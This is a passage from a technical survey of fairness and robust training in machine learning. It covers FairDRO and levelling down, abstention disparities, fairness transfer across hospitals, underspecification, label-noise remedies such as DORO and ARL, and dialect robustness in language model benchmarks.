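| ρ | Weight on the worse-off group | Weight on the better-off group | Original | Levelled-down | Men-only upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
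| 4 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.28 |

When ρ is 4, the levelled-down model scores better because men's error rate has a negative weight. The original model's score is 1.5 × 0.20 − 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.24. If men's error rate rises from 12% to 20%, the amount subtracted grows from 0.06 to 0.10 and the score improves to 0.20. Each extra error on men improves the score until their error rate equals women's.

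When ρ is 1, the objective is the same as group DRO's for two groups. When ρ is below 1, both weights are positive and the men-only upgrade scores better. Choosing ρ therefore means deciding how much of the better-served group's accuracy to give up for a smaller gap.

FairDRO applies the formula separately to each label, so it compares sick women with sick men and healthy women with healthy men. With two labels, closing both gaps gives equalized odds. FairDRO uses error rates to set the group weights but trains the model on a smooth loss. On the COMPAS reoffending data, the better-served group's weight was sometimes negative early in training before it stabilized.

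### What the FairDRO experiments found

Jung and colleagues tested versions of the method with different parts removed. They used census records (Adult), COMPAS, face photographs labelled by age (UTKFace) and online comments labelled for toxicity (CivilComments). In the table, the first figure in each cell is the lowest accuracy for any combination of group and label. The second is the largest accuracy gap between groups with the same label, averaged over the labels. The last column averages the results across the four datasets.

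| Method | Adult | COMPAS | UTKFace | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 76.9 / 6.8 | 50.8 / 14.5 | 61.0 / 19.4 | 61.3 / 12.2 | 62.5 / 13.3 |
| Group DRO | 78.6 / 6.2 | 57.6 / 6.7 | 61.0 / 18.2 | 69.7 / 12.6 | 66.7 / 10.9 |
| Chi-squared ball over all groups and labels, with negative weights | 77.5 / 1.6 | 55.9 / 6.3 | 45.8 / 20.8 | 63.7 / 8.9 | 60.7 / 9.4 |
| Group DRO within each label | 77.7 / 5.9 | 53.6 / 6.4 | 63.8 / 14.5 | 71.5 / 9.2 | 66.6 / 9.0 |
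| Chi-squared ball within each label, no negative weights | 77.4 / 5.8 | 53.9 / 6.4 | 66.5 / 13.8 | 67.2 / 7.9 | 66.3 / 8.5 |
| FairDRO | 75.6 / 2.0 | 53.9 / 5.2 | 65.8 / 14.3 | 62.9 / 7.1 | 64.5 / 7.1 |

Of the five DRO versions, group DRO had the best worst-group accuracy on average, but also the largest gap. It beat the version applied within each label by only 0.1 points in worst-group accuracy, though, and the pattern doesn't hold on every dataset. The mismatch is clearest on CivilComments, where group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by more than 8 points without narrowing the gap. The gap rose from 12.2 to 12.6, which is too small a change to mean much, since ERM's gap had a standard deviation of 2.4 points across four runs. On the other three datasets, group DRO narrowed the gap compared with ERM, and on COMPAS it more than halved it.

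The last two rows show that negative weights narrowed the gap on three datasets and lowered worst-group accuracy on three. On Adult, the gap fell from 5.8 to 2.0 points, but worst-group accuracy fell below ERM's. On the other three datasets, FairDRO still beat ERM on both measures. Jung and colleagues chose each method's settings to give the smallest gap while keeping at least 95% of ERM's accuracy, which allows losses in worst-group accuracy like the one on Adult.

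Some methods may avoid the conflict. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) extends group DRO to allow for changes within each group as well as between groups, and reports higher worst-group accuracy and smaller disparities.

### Levelling down in practice

Levelling down happens in practice. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) compared fairness methods on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. On average across 13 tasks, such as recognising eyeglasses, every existing method tested lowered accuracy for both men and women, usually with a larger loss for the better-served group. This goes further than ordinary levelling down, because the worst-off group loses too.

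Zietlow and colleagues start from a problem that Sagawa and colleagues met with group DRO. Large networks fit their training images almost perfectly, so a penalty for unequal training errors has nothing to correct. On new images, the gap in errors between groups depends on how well the model generalizes to each group, which the penalty doesn't measure. A method can still appear to succeed by making the model less accurate, since random guessing satisfies equalized odds perfectly. Zietlow and colleagues suggest that some methods do this by adding noise to training.

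They tried instead to improve generalization with synthetic photographs. Their method repeatedly finds the worst-served group on held-out data and generates new training images for it by blending existing ones. With 10,000 real training images and men and women as the groups, worst-group accuracy rose from 85.7% to 85.9%, but the gap in true-positive rates widened from 23.2 to 25.0 points. When they also split each sex by the correct answer, worst-group accuracy rose from 62.2% to 64.4% and the true-positive gap fell from 19.4 to 13.3 points. The finer groups help because a low true-positive rate now shows up as a high error rate in one of them. Overall accuracy fell by 0.7 points.

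Levelling down seems less common with tabular data, such as census and credit records. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested eight fairness methods on 44 tasks. Depending on the method, disadvantaged groups' true-positive rates rose by a large amount in 22% to 88% of tasks, and advantaged groups' rates fell by a large amount in 25% to 63%. Gains for one group therefore tended to come with losses for the other. This fits Zietlow and colleagues' explanation, because simpler models trained on tabular data make training errors that a fairness method can redistribute. Applying the best method only to disadvantaged groups kept most of the benefit without lowering the other groups' rates.

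However, a higher true-positive rate can come with more false alarms, so these results don't show that predictions became more accurate for anyone. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) found that adjusting decision thresholds to achieve equalized odds lowered accuracy by 13.3 points, both overall and for the worst-off group. Equalized odds requires every group to have the same true-positive and false-positive rates, so if a model's scores are less informative for one group, the best pair of rates available to that group limits everyone.

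### Why developers level down, and an alternative

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that levelling down is rarely justified in machine learning. They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer but misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. The developer can find more of these cases by moving uncertain Black patients from "low risk" to "high risk", but this also causes more false alarms. At some point the false alarms become too many to accept. The only way to close the remaining gap is then to move some white patients from "high risk" to "low risk", which leaves more of their cancers undetected and helps no Black patient.

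A developer may do this without intending to. Developers usually pick the most accurate model that meets a fairness condition. Changing the least certain decisions in both groups lowers accuracy less than changing more confident decisions in one group, so the most accurate solution often makes results worse for the better-served group. This doesn't show in the usual reports, which give only the gap between the groups and not each group's results.

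Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rate constraints, which require every group to reach a chosen level on a measure such as the true-positive rate. Worsening one group's results can't help meet such a constraint. If the hospital required an error rate of at most 20% for every group and then chose the most accurate model, it would pick the men-only upgrade.

These constraints also have drawbacks. On census data, the researchers equalized how often a model predicted high incomes for women and men by raising the women's rate and leaving the men's unchanged. This usually reduces accuracy more than ordinary demographic parity does. It also helps women only if being labelled a high earner benefits them even when the label is wrong. And a hospital with a fixed number of beds, for example, can't offer more to one group without offering fewer to another.

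The same problem can arise in law. Under a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta agreed to bring the audience for housing ads closer to the mix of people eligible to see them. The metric compares each group's share of an ad's views with its share of the eligible audience, weighted by how many ads people see. Suppose men and women should each receive half the views, but men receive 6,000 and women 4,000. Meta could remove the disparity by showing the ad to men 2,000 fewer times, which would benefit no women.

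In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran pairs of identical ads, one with Meta's mitigation system and one without. The system reduced the disparity between groups, but the ads reached fewer people for the same money. An alternative that split each ad's budget reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, so fairness did not require the loss. Simulations in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggest that a platform could also meet a fairness rule by showing important ads less often to the better-served group, but not if it had to keep total views unchanged.

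### Does equality matter in itself?

The choice between the three screening models depends partly on what makes inequality bad. The maximin ideal, which gives priority to the worst-off, ranks all three equally. A version that breaks ties by looking at the next-worst group favours the men-only upgrade. Strict egalitarians, who value equality above everything else, would choose the levelled-down model. Mittelstadt and colleagues set out the main objection to strict egalitarianism, that an outcome can't be better if it is better for nobody.

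Most egalitarians are pluralists, who value both equality and welfare. They can reply that the levelled-down model is better in one respect, because men and women do equally well, but worse overall. The FairDRO score also combines the two values, by adding a penalty for inequality to the average loss. With two groups, a pluralist can avoid levelling down by keeping ρ below 1, so that extra mistakes on the better-served group always make the score worse. The philosophers Thomas Christiano and Will Braynen instead reject the assumption that equality favours levelling down. They argue that the principle of equality itself favours outcomes in which everyone is better off over those in which everyone is worse off.

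Inequality can also harm people through its effects. Suppose 50 qualified men and 50 qualified women apply for 60 jobs, and an employer chooses at random among those whom a model identifies as qualified. If the model identifies 44 of the men and 40 of the women, women can expect 40/84 of the jobs, or about 28.6. If an upgraded model identifies 48 men and still 40 women, women can expect only about 27.3. They could expect 30 if the model identified 40 of each. Worst-group error doesn't reflect this harm because it depends only on the model's accuracy for women, the worse-off group here. The argument is much weaker for cancer screening, since detecting a man's cancer doesn't usually prevent a doctor from detecting a woman's.

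Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down can be justified when it removes an entrenched advantage or puts pressure on an institution to change. In Benton County, Oregon, officials stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the courts considered whether same-sex couples could marry. A developer might similarly limit a model's accuracy for its most profitable customers until it works well for everyone. But levelling down can also express contempt. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all. Nobody can distinguish these cases by error rates alone, so anyone who defends levelling down as a way to remove an advantage or prompt change needs evidence about its wider effects.

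### Models that abstain when unsure

In selective classification, a model can make fewer mistakes by passing cases to a person when its confidence is low. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested this method on five datasets where models tend to learn shortcuts. Average accuracy on the cases the model kept rose on all five datasets, but the worst-served group often gained less than the others.

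On MultiNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, a threshold that made the model decide half the cases and abstain on the rest raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next-worst. Both groups gained, but the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 points. On CelebA, the worst group's accuracy fell as the model abstained more often.

To explain this, Jones and colleagues give each prediction a margin, which is the model's confidence with a positive sign if the prediction is right and a negative sign if it is wrong. With a threshold of τ, the model abstains when the margin lies between −τ and τ. Suppose the threshold is 1 and three groups' margins follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 1, 0.25 and −0.25.

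| Centre of the margins | Accuracy without abstention | Cases still decided | Accuracy on those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 52% | 96% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 33% | 68% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 33% | 32% |

Abstention removes a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones only where the model is right more often than not. In the third group, the model's confident answers are wrong even more often than its hesitant ones. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of symmetric margin distributions, a group's accuracy steadily rises with the confidence threshold if it starts above 50% and falls if it starts below.

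For the worst group, the models did substantially worse than an imaginary model that made the same numbers of right and wrong decisions but abstained without regard to group. In a chest X-ray task, the models had learned to associate fluid around the lung with the tube that doctors use to drain it, so they did badly on patients who had the fluid but no tube. This group matters a great deal because these patients might still need treatment.

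Training with group DRO largely solved the problem. It made accuracy and the spread of margins more similar across groups, and abstention then consistently improved the worst group's accuracy. In this case, lowering worst-group error did make abstention fairer, though small gaps remained on the X-rays and on bird photographs.

Even if the model were equally accurate for every group on the cases it decides, some groups could still have to wait for a person to decide more often than others. In the example above, the model leaves 48% of cases in the first group to a person, and 67% in the other two. Jones and colleagues leave the question of whether such differences are fair to future work.

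### Evidence from newer and larger models

Larger models can raise accuracy for every group without narrowing the gap between groups. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compared models with about 4 billion to 90 billion parameters, in four families that process both images and text. Worst-group accuracy generally rose with size, and the larger models also did better on demographic parity and equalized odds, but the accuracy gap didn't always narrow. In the LLaVA family, average accuracy rose from 68% to 71% while the gap grew from 3.9 to 7.3 points.

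A newer design doesn't reliably close gaps either. *CIFA* (2026) compared ResNet-50, an older image network, with the more recent ViT-B/16 on two collections of faces. On UTKFace, the newer network raised worst-group accuracy from 65.9% to 74.2% and narrowed the gap between worst-group and overall accuracy by 7 points. On FairFace, worst-group accuracy was almost unchanged and the gap was slightly larger, at 21.6 points. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) examined ways of adapting large pretrained models to a medical task. The methods with better overall performance didn't consistently have smaller disparities, though the study used only one dataset.

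Gaps can also widen when developers compress a large model into a smaller one. In *Distilling Foundation Models for Agentic What-If Reasoning* (2026), a small model learned to imitate a larger one's predictions on census records. True-positive rates rose for all four racial groups, but the equalized-odds gap between them grew from 43.1 to 49.0 points. The gap between men and women narrowed from 9.3 to 8.0 points. The racial comparison is uncertain because it included any group with at least 20 people, in a test set of only 2,000.

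These comparisons show that the mismatch persists in newer models, but they don't test whether group DRO causes it, because the models differ in size, design or training data. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) does use group DRO to train language models, but it groups problems by difficulty, so a gain on the hardest problems needn't benefit any particular group of people.

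## Which failures do robust and fair training methods share?

When a developer narrows the gap between groups or raises worst-group accuracy, the gain is specific to one trained model, one population and one list of groups. It can disappear at a new hospital, after retraining with a different random seed, or when someone measures a group not on the list. Wrong labels can also mislead methods that search for badly served people. Researchers have tried remedies for each of these problems, including some that one field borrowed from the other.

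### A model that is fair at one site may be unfair at the next

In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) trained a network to identify skin conditions from photographs taken at 17 US sites. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on new patients from the same service and 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia.

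The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 rather than 40, so a difference in their skin conditions might only reflect their age. To find out what else had changed, the researchers took three steps:

1. They trained a classifier to tell US patients from Colombian ones by age and sex alone.
2. They used its predictions to weight the patients, so that both populations had the same mix of ages and sexes.
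3. They compared how common each condition was in the weighted populations.

Three conditions still differed. A similar test showed that the photographs differed after allowing for age, sex and condition. For one condition in older women, the median case had three photographs in the US and five in Colombia. Every part of the data had changed, so guarantees that require some part to stay fixed could not apply.

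The other case came from a single hospital. A model used the first 24 hours of a patient's records to predict whether they would stay in intensive care for more than three days. The researchers trained it in the general units and tested it in the cardiac units. The accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both, but patients aged 45 to 64 went from being among the worse served in the general units to among the better served in the cardiac ones.

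Schrouff and colleagues then adjusted the predictions to satisfy equalized odds by age in the general units. The adjustment worked there, and reduced the accuracy gap to 0.8 points. In the cardiac units, it widened the accuracy gap to 11.4 points and raised the equalized-odds gap from 5 to 16 points.

The change in pattern is a likely explanation. Suppose a group's accuracy is 7 points below everyone else's in the general units and 4 points above in the cardiac units. A correction that raises the group's relative accuracy by 7 points in both closes the first gap and widens the second to 11 points.

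### How far fairness can fall

If a developer can bound how much the population will change, they can calculate how much fairness could suffer. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022) derives such limits for several fairness measures.

Suppose that only the share of qualified people in each group changes, while qualified people still look the same to the model and so do unqualified ones. The formula from the income experiment, π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR, then gives each group's acceptance rate, with π as the share who are qualified. If π changes by some amount, the acceptance rate changes by that amount times TPR − FPR. For two groups, therefore,

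new parity gap ≤ old parity gap + B₁ × |TPR₁ − FPR₁| + B₂ × |TPR₂ − FPR₂|

where B₁ and B₂ are the largest changes in π that the developer expects.

The hiring model described at the start accepts 90% of qualified people in group 1, 60% in group 2, and 10% of unqualified people in both. Its parity gap is 33 points. If each group's share of qualified people can change by up to 10 points, the gap can grow to at most 33 + 8 + 5 = 46 points, which happens if the share rises from 60% to 70% in group 1 and falls from 30% to 20% in group 2. If both shares rise by 10 points, the gap is only 36 points.

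A more accurate model has a larger difference between its true-positive and false-positive rates, so its parity gap can change more. Chen and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and guarantees that fairness will transfer. The trade-off doesn't arise for equalized odds, which still holds after this kind of change.

A different limit applies if the mix of applicants changes but the link between their features and their qualifications does not. Let a be a group's old acceptance rate. For each type of applicant, divide how common that type is in the new population by how common it was in the old one, and let V be the variance of this ratio. The group's acceptance rate can change by at most

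√(a × (1 − a) × V)

The change in the acceptance rate equals the covariance between the ratio and acceptance, so it can't exceed the product of their standard deviations. A V of 0.04 means that a typical type of applicant has become about 20% more or less common. The acceptance rate can then change by at most 10 points if it started at 50%, and by at most 6 if it started at 10%.

Chen and colleagues compared their limits with actual changes in the parity gap, using about 1.6 million US census records. For models trained on a state's 2014 data and used in 2018, the limit was higher than the actual change but of the same order of magnitude. For models moved from one state to another, the limit was useful only at some decision thresholds. The limits also can't be added together when several things change at once, as happened in both medical cases.

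### Does advice about fairness transfer?

More recently, Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, tested on six tasks whether eight general practices for building fair models still work when the data change. Their method resembles a search for adversarial examples, except that it alters a whole dataset instead of a single input. It infers a graph of which features cause which others. The data usually don't settle the direction of every causal link, so the method generates a new dataset from each possible version of the graph and checks whether the practice still has the same effect.

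Some advice favors keeping all available features because dropping some tends to increase unfairness. In census records, whether this held depended on whether gender was assumed to influence occupation or the reverse, which the data did not establish. Under one assumption, dropping working hours and marital status widened the gap in true-positive rates by 15 points. Under the other, dropping features always narrowed the gap, by up to 13 points.

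Two well-known ways of adjusting a finished model's predictions also gave inconsistent results in most tests. Changing a logistic regression model's settings had more stable effects. These tests were designed to find failures and used synthetic data, so they are better evidence that a practice can fail than of how often it does.

### Remedies for a new site

Schrouff and colleagues recommend collecting data early from the places where a model will be used, and monitoring its fairness afterwards. A more technical remedy is to use only inputs whose relationships stay the same across sites, but this would have left the intensive-care model with no inputs.

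Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments*, cite methods designed for distribution shift that improved fairness, and fairness methods that helped with distribution shift. But they warn that solving the two problems separately can give worse results than solving them together. A developer could address both by training a model whose internal representations are similar across both hospitals and demographic groups. The intensive-care result supports the warning, since a fairness correction that ignored the change of unit made the model less fair.

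### Models with equal accuracy can behave differently

Even at a single site, a developer may not know which model the training procedure will produce. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere.

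This differs from the shortcut problem described earlier, in which using the X-ray machine's signature makes the model more accurate in training. Suppose instead that the signature and the state of the lungs each identify every COVID-19 patient in the data. A model that relies on the lungs and one that relies on the signature are then equally accurate on that data, but only the first will work at the next hospital. Which of the two training produces may depend on the random numbers used to start it.

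D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of the image network ResNet-50 that differed only in these random numbers. They did the same with 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger collection of photographs. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
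| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied 24 times as much on pixelated images as on the originals. A copy's accuracy on the original images poorly predicted its accuracy on altered ones. More data and a larger network raised accuracy but did not remove the variation.

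The same thing happened with stereotypes. The researchers trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to judge how similar two sentences are. They then measured how much the score for a pair such as "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking" changed when "man" replaced "woman". The correlation between these changes and the real share of women in each profession was 0.7 in some versions and only 0.3 in others. All the versions were about equally good at the task, and the more accurate ones did not rely much more on gender.

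The evidence on skin type is weaker. Ten copies of a dermatology model varied more in accuracy within some skin types than overall. Chance could easily explain most of this extra variation, but probably not for one type, which had 798 images.

A developer can respond by training several copies of a model and choosing one that also passes tests of fairness and robustness. This may sacrifice little accuracy, since the less stereotyped versions of BERT were hardly less accurate. The developer needs a test for each property that matters. When D'Amour and colleagues tested 100 language models on altered sentences, good performance on one kind of alteration was usually a poor guide to performance on the others. They did not check whether the copies that performed best on corrupted images were also the fairest.

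Small groups make the choice harder. The dermatology test set had only 109 images of one skin type. An accuracy of 70% on so few images has a standard error of about 4 points, so a copy may look fairest only by chance. Auditing by group, a standard tool in fairness research, revealed the same instability as the robustness tests. But these models date from 2020, and BERT's 340 million parameters are few by current standards, so the amount of variation may differ in newer models.

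### When a high loss means a wrong label

CVaR and divergence-ball DRO give more weight to examples with high losses, but wrong labels also cause high losses, especially when the model is otherwise accurate. Suppose 50 of 1,000 training examples are mislabelled, and CVaR puts all its weight on the 100 with the highest losses. If all 50 mislabelled examples are among those 100, they receive half the weight, compared with 5% under ERM. The model can then lower its training loss by fitting the wrong labels. Correctly labelled examples with unpredictable outcomes have a similar effect.

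*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) investigated this with the COMPAS reoffending data. Both CVaR and chi-squared DRO did worse than ERM, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training. The researchers then removed 1,000 of the 5,049 training examples in five rounds, each time training with ERM and discarding the 200 examples with the highest losses. On the remaining data, both DRO methods were stable and accurate. After the researchers flipped 20% of the remaining labels, ERM got only slightly worse, but both DRO methods got much worse.

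The flipped labels are stronger evidence than the removals. The people removed made up a fifth of the dataset, and it is unlikely that all of them had wrong labels. Some may have been the badly served people whom DRO is meant to help.

Their remedy, called DORO, comes from robust statistics, the study of estimates that a few bad data points can't ruin. For each batch of training examples, the method works as follows:

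1. Compute the loss on every example.
2. Set aside a small fraction ε with the highest losses.
3. Apply CVaR or chi-squared DRO to the rest and update the model.

With 1,000 examples and an ε of 1%, the method ignores the 10 highest losses and looks for the worst-off among the other 990. The table shows accuracy on the worst group.

| Method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.8% | 53.9% | 64.6% |
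| CVaR | 68.2% | 66.4% | 63.9% |
| CVaR with DORO | 69.1% | 72.2% | 68.0% |
| Chi-squared DRO | 67.3% | 67.8% | 65.6% |
| Chi-squared DRO with DORO | 69.2% | 68.3% | 67.2% |

DORO helped in all six comparisons, though some of the gains are within the margin of error. A tool from robust statistics therefore improved a measure of fairness. Even without this tool, DRO beat ERM by more than 12 points on the worst group in CelebA, so noise doesn't always ruin the method. However, average accuracy fell from 95% to about 83%.

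A filter based on loss can't separate mislabeled examples from correctly labeled examples in a group the model fits poorly, because both can have high loss. The smallest group in CelebA makes up about 0.8% of the data. If its members had the highest losses, a filter that removes the 1% of examples with the highest loss could remove all of them.

*Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) proposes a form of DRO that doesn't optimize directly for the worst case. It still tends to give outliers too much weight, so the paper adds a filter like DORO's. According to *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025), DORO's algorithm has no guarantee that training will converge, and its filter can fail even at estimating an average from data with outliers.

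### Looking for patterns in the errors

Another approach is to ignore errors that follow no pattern. *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues, 2020) introduces a method, ARL, that uses a second model in place of the opponent that can weight each example separately. The second model takes a person's features and label as input and is trained to assign weights that raise the main model's loss. In the paper's experiments the second model was linear, so it could give extra weight to a broad region, such as low earners with a positive label, but couldn't pick out mistakes scattered at random.

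They compared it with other methods on census records (Adult), COMPAS, and law students' bar exam results (LSAC). The table gives the lowest AUC among groups defined by race, sex or both. AUC is the chance that the model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one.

| Method | Group labels used in training | Adult | LSAC | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 0.867 | 0.790 | 0.674 |
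| DRO, original tuning | No | 0.843 | 0.638 | 0.572 |
| DRO, tuned for overall AUC | No | 0.869 | 0.683 | 0.616 |
| ARL | No | 0.881 | 0.798 | 0.658 |
| Balancing by group | Yes | 0.876 | 0.772 | 0.679 |
| Balancing by group and label | Yes | 0.877 | 0.784 | 0.678 |
| MinDiff, a penalty for gaps between groups | Yes | 0.835 | 0.805 | 0.645 |

ARL did better than DRO on all three datasets but had at most a small advantage over ERM. It beat ERM by 0.8 points on LSAC and did worse than ERM on COMPAS. ARL's large margin over DRO on LSAC mostly reflects DRO's poor result, since ERM also beat both versions of DRO by more than 10 points. MinDiff, which used group labels, had the best result on LSAC.

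Lahoti and colleagues suspect that noisy labels explain DRO's poor results on COMPAS. They tested this by randomly flipping labels in the census data, with DRO set to protect any group that makes up at least 20% of the population. DRO and ARL performed about equally well while fewer than 20% of the labels were wrong, but beyond that point DRO got much worse. This fits the earlier arithmetic, because the opponent can put all its weight on the mislabeled examples once they outnumber the smallest protected group.

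Random label flips are the easiest errors for ARL to ignore. If prejudiced managers had labelled qualified people in one group as unqualified, the errors would follow a pattern, so the second model could find them and give them extra weight. ARL also needs the remaining features and the label to carry some information about group membership. On COMPAS, a simple model predicted race from them with only 61% accuracy.

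### Groups that nobody named

Methods that use group labels avoid some of these problems but protect only the groups specified. Suppose a model makes the following mistakes on four sets of 100 people.

| | Younger | Older | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 5 | 25 | 15% |
| Women | 25 | 5 | 15% |
| Both sexes | 15% | 15% | 15% |

A model can have a 15% error rate for men, women, younger people and older people, and so look fair to a developer who lists only those four groups, while its error rate for older men and younger women is 25%. Group DRO with these four groups would not distinguish this model from one with a 15% error rate for every combination of sex and age. Zhai and colleagues judged their COMPAS models on a similar list (white people, everyone else, men and women), which could miss the same kind of pattern.

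Listing combinations of attributes is the obvious remedy, but each combination has fewer people in it. ARL instead searches for groups. Lahoti and colleagues gave ARL's second model the group labels in place of people's other features. This raised the lowest AUC by 0.1 points on the census data, 0.3 on LSAC and 2.3 on COMPAS, where groups were harder to infer.

### Simple balancing as a yardstick

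A developer who has group labels can use a basic method that weights each example by the inverse of its group's share of the data. If one group makes up 10% of the data and another 90%, each example from the smaller group gets nine times the weight of one from the larger group, so the two groups count equally. More complex methods should at least outperform this one.

Balancing is a serious competitor to ARL and group DRO, but experiments have not shown that it is generally as good. In the comparison by Lahoti and colleagues, balancing came within half a point of ARL on the census data and beat it by 2 points on COMPAS, but on LSAC it did worse than both ARL and ERM. This comparison also favours balancing in one respect, because ARL had no group labels. Sagawa and colleagues had similarly mixed results when they compared fixed weights with group DRO.

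### Tuning with information that developers lack

A method that needs no group labels in training may still need them for tuning. Zhai and colleagues chose their final models, and the values of α and ε, by accuracy on the worst group, which requires group labels. They tried choosing models without labels, for example by the lowest CVaR, but found no satisfactory way. Lahoti and colleagues did all their tuning without group labels, which may be one reason DRO did so much worse in their experiments.

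Robustness research has the same problem with new sites. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) compared ERM with seven domain generalization methods, including group DRO and IRM. Such methods train a model on several sites and aim to make it work at one it has never seen. The data were intensive-care records from four regions and chest X-rays from four sources. The researchers tuned each method on the training sites or on a separate validation site, never on the test site.

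On the X-rays, no method was consistently and significantly better than ERM. The researchers also made the task harder by adding artificial shortcuts to the intensive-care records. One shortcut was a copy of the correct answer with some entries flipped. In the most extreme version, the copy was right 80% to 100% of the time at the training sites and 10% of the time at the test site. Some methods did slightly better than ERM, but only when the shortcut was strong.

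They also created datasets in which the outcome was more common in one sex, by an amount that varied between sites. None of the methods produced a fairer model than ERM without reducing overall performance. Adragna and colleagues' better results for IRM relied on settings chosen using the test data. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which most of the gains on a standard test of coloured digits disappeared when researchers stopped tuning on the test environment. The clinical result is therefore a better guide to what a hospital could expect from these methods, at least as they stood in 2021.

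Tuning was still a problem in 2026. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* compared five ways of removing shortcuts from image classifiers when data are scarce. Earlier tests often had plenty of minority examples in the validation data. This study kept the shortcut there too, which left very few examples for checking whether a method had removed it. Tuning was unreliable under these conditions. If a validation set contains five minority images, one extra mistake lowers accuracy on that group by 20 points.

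Four of the five methods, including group DRO, needed group labels. The researchers tested these four with the true labels and again with labels from a tool that groups images by which parts influenced the model's decision. The tool worked poorly in the cases where a developer would need it most, when the features were complex or the minority group was very small.

The most consistently effective method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, needs no group labels. It alters training images just enough to change the model's decision, which can reveal that the model relies on something irrelevant, such as a watermark. It then adds the altered images to the training data to reduce that reliance. Sidney Bender, who co-wrote the study, also led the work that introduced this method, so an independent comparison would be useful. The study covers shortcuts in images, and a method that removes a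 watermark may not work as well when the shortcut is a person's age or sex.

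## Do the same links hold for language models?

A pneumonia detector is either right or wrong about a patient, so researchers can count its mistakes in each group. Language models often do work that has no single correct answer, such as summarizing an email or giving advice. Without a correct label, researchers have no true-positive rates to compare and no obvious loss to put into a worst-case objective.

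It is also less clear which people to compare. Suppose a landlord asks a model to summarize emails from rental applicants. The model could serve landlords of every background equally well and still describe applicants less favourably if they write in a dialect. Annotators matter too, because developers train models on their ratings of sample answers.

### Fairness as robustness to a rewritten question

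Researchers can avoid the problem of the missing label by testing only tasks with fixed answers. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) took this approach in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), a benchmark that compared 30 models. They altered each question in ways that shouldn't change its answer. To measure robustness, they added common misspellings and changed capital letters. To measure fairness, they rewrote the question in African American English or swapped words associated with a race or gender. Each score is a worst case, so a model does well only if it answers every version correctly.

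Accuracy, robustness and fairness were very strongly correlated on every task. Liang and colleagues had expected this for robustness but found it surprising for fairness, and they think it partly reflects how they measured the two. For example, suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly in standard English, and 80 of them in both standard and African American English. Another model answers 60 in standard English and 58 in both. The fairness score is the share answered correctly in both dialects, so the first model scores 80% and the second 58%. The more accurate model looks much fairer, even though it loses ten correct answers when the dialect changes and the other model loses only two.

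The correlation also had exceptions. On questions about stories, one of the most accurate models fell from 72.6% to 38.9% when the researchers added misspellings and similar changes.

Rewriting a question changes its wording but not its subject, so the test misses differences in what people write about. Liang and colleagues acknowledge this, and also tested models on real tweets. They measured how badly each model predicted the text, in bits per byte (lower is better). The most accurate model on these tweets scored 1.506 for White English and 2.114 for African American English, which is 40% worse.

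HELM's fairness test has a larger gap, because it checks only whether the model's answer is right, not how the model describes people. For generated text, Liang and colleagues counted words instead. If a model's answers contain five male words and two female ones, the shares are 71% and 29%, and the bias score is their average distance from 50%, or 0.21. These scores were mostly low, but counting words can't reveal a harsh judgment of someone whose group isn't mentioned.

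### Judging people by their dialect

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, looked for exactly that kind of judgment. They adapted an experiment in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and rate the speakers:

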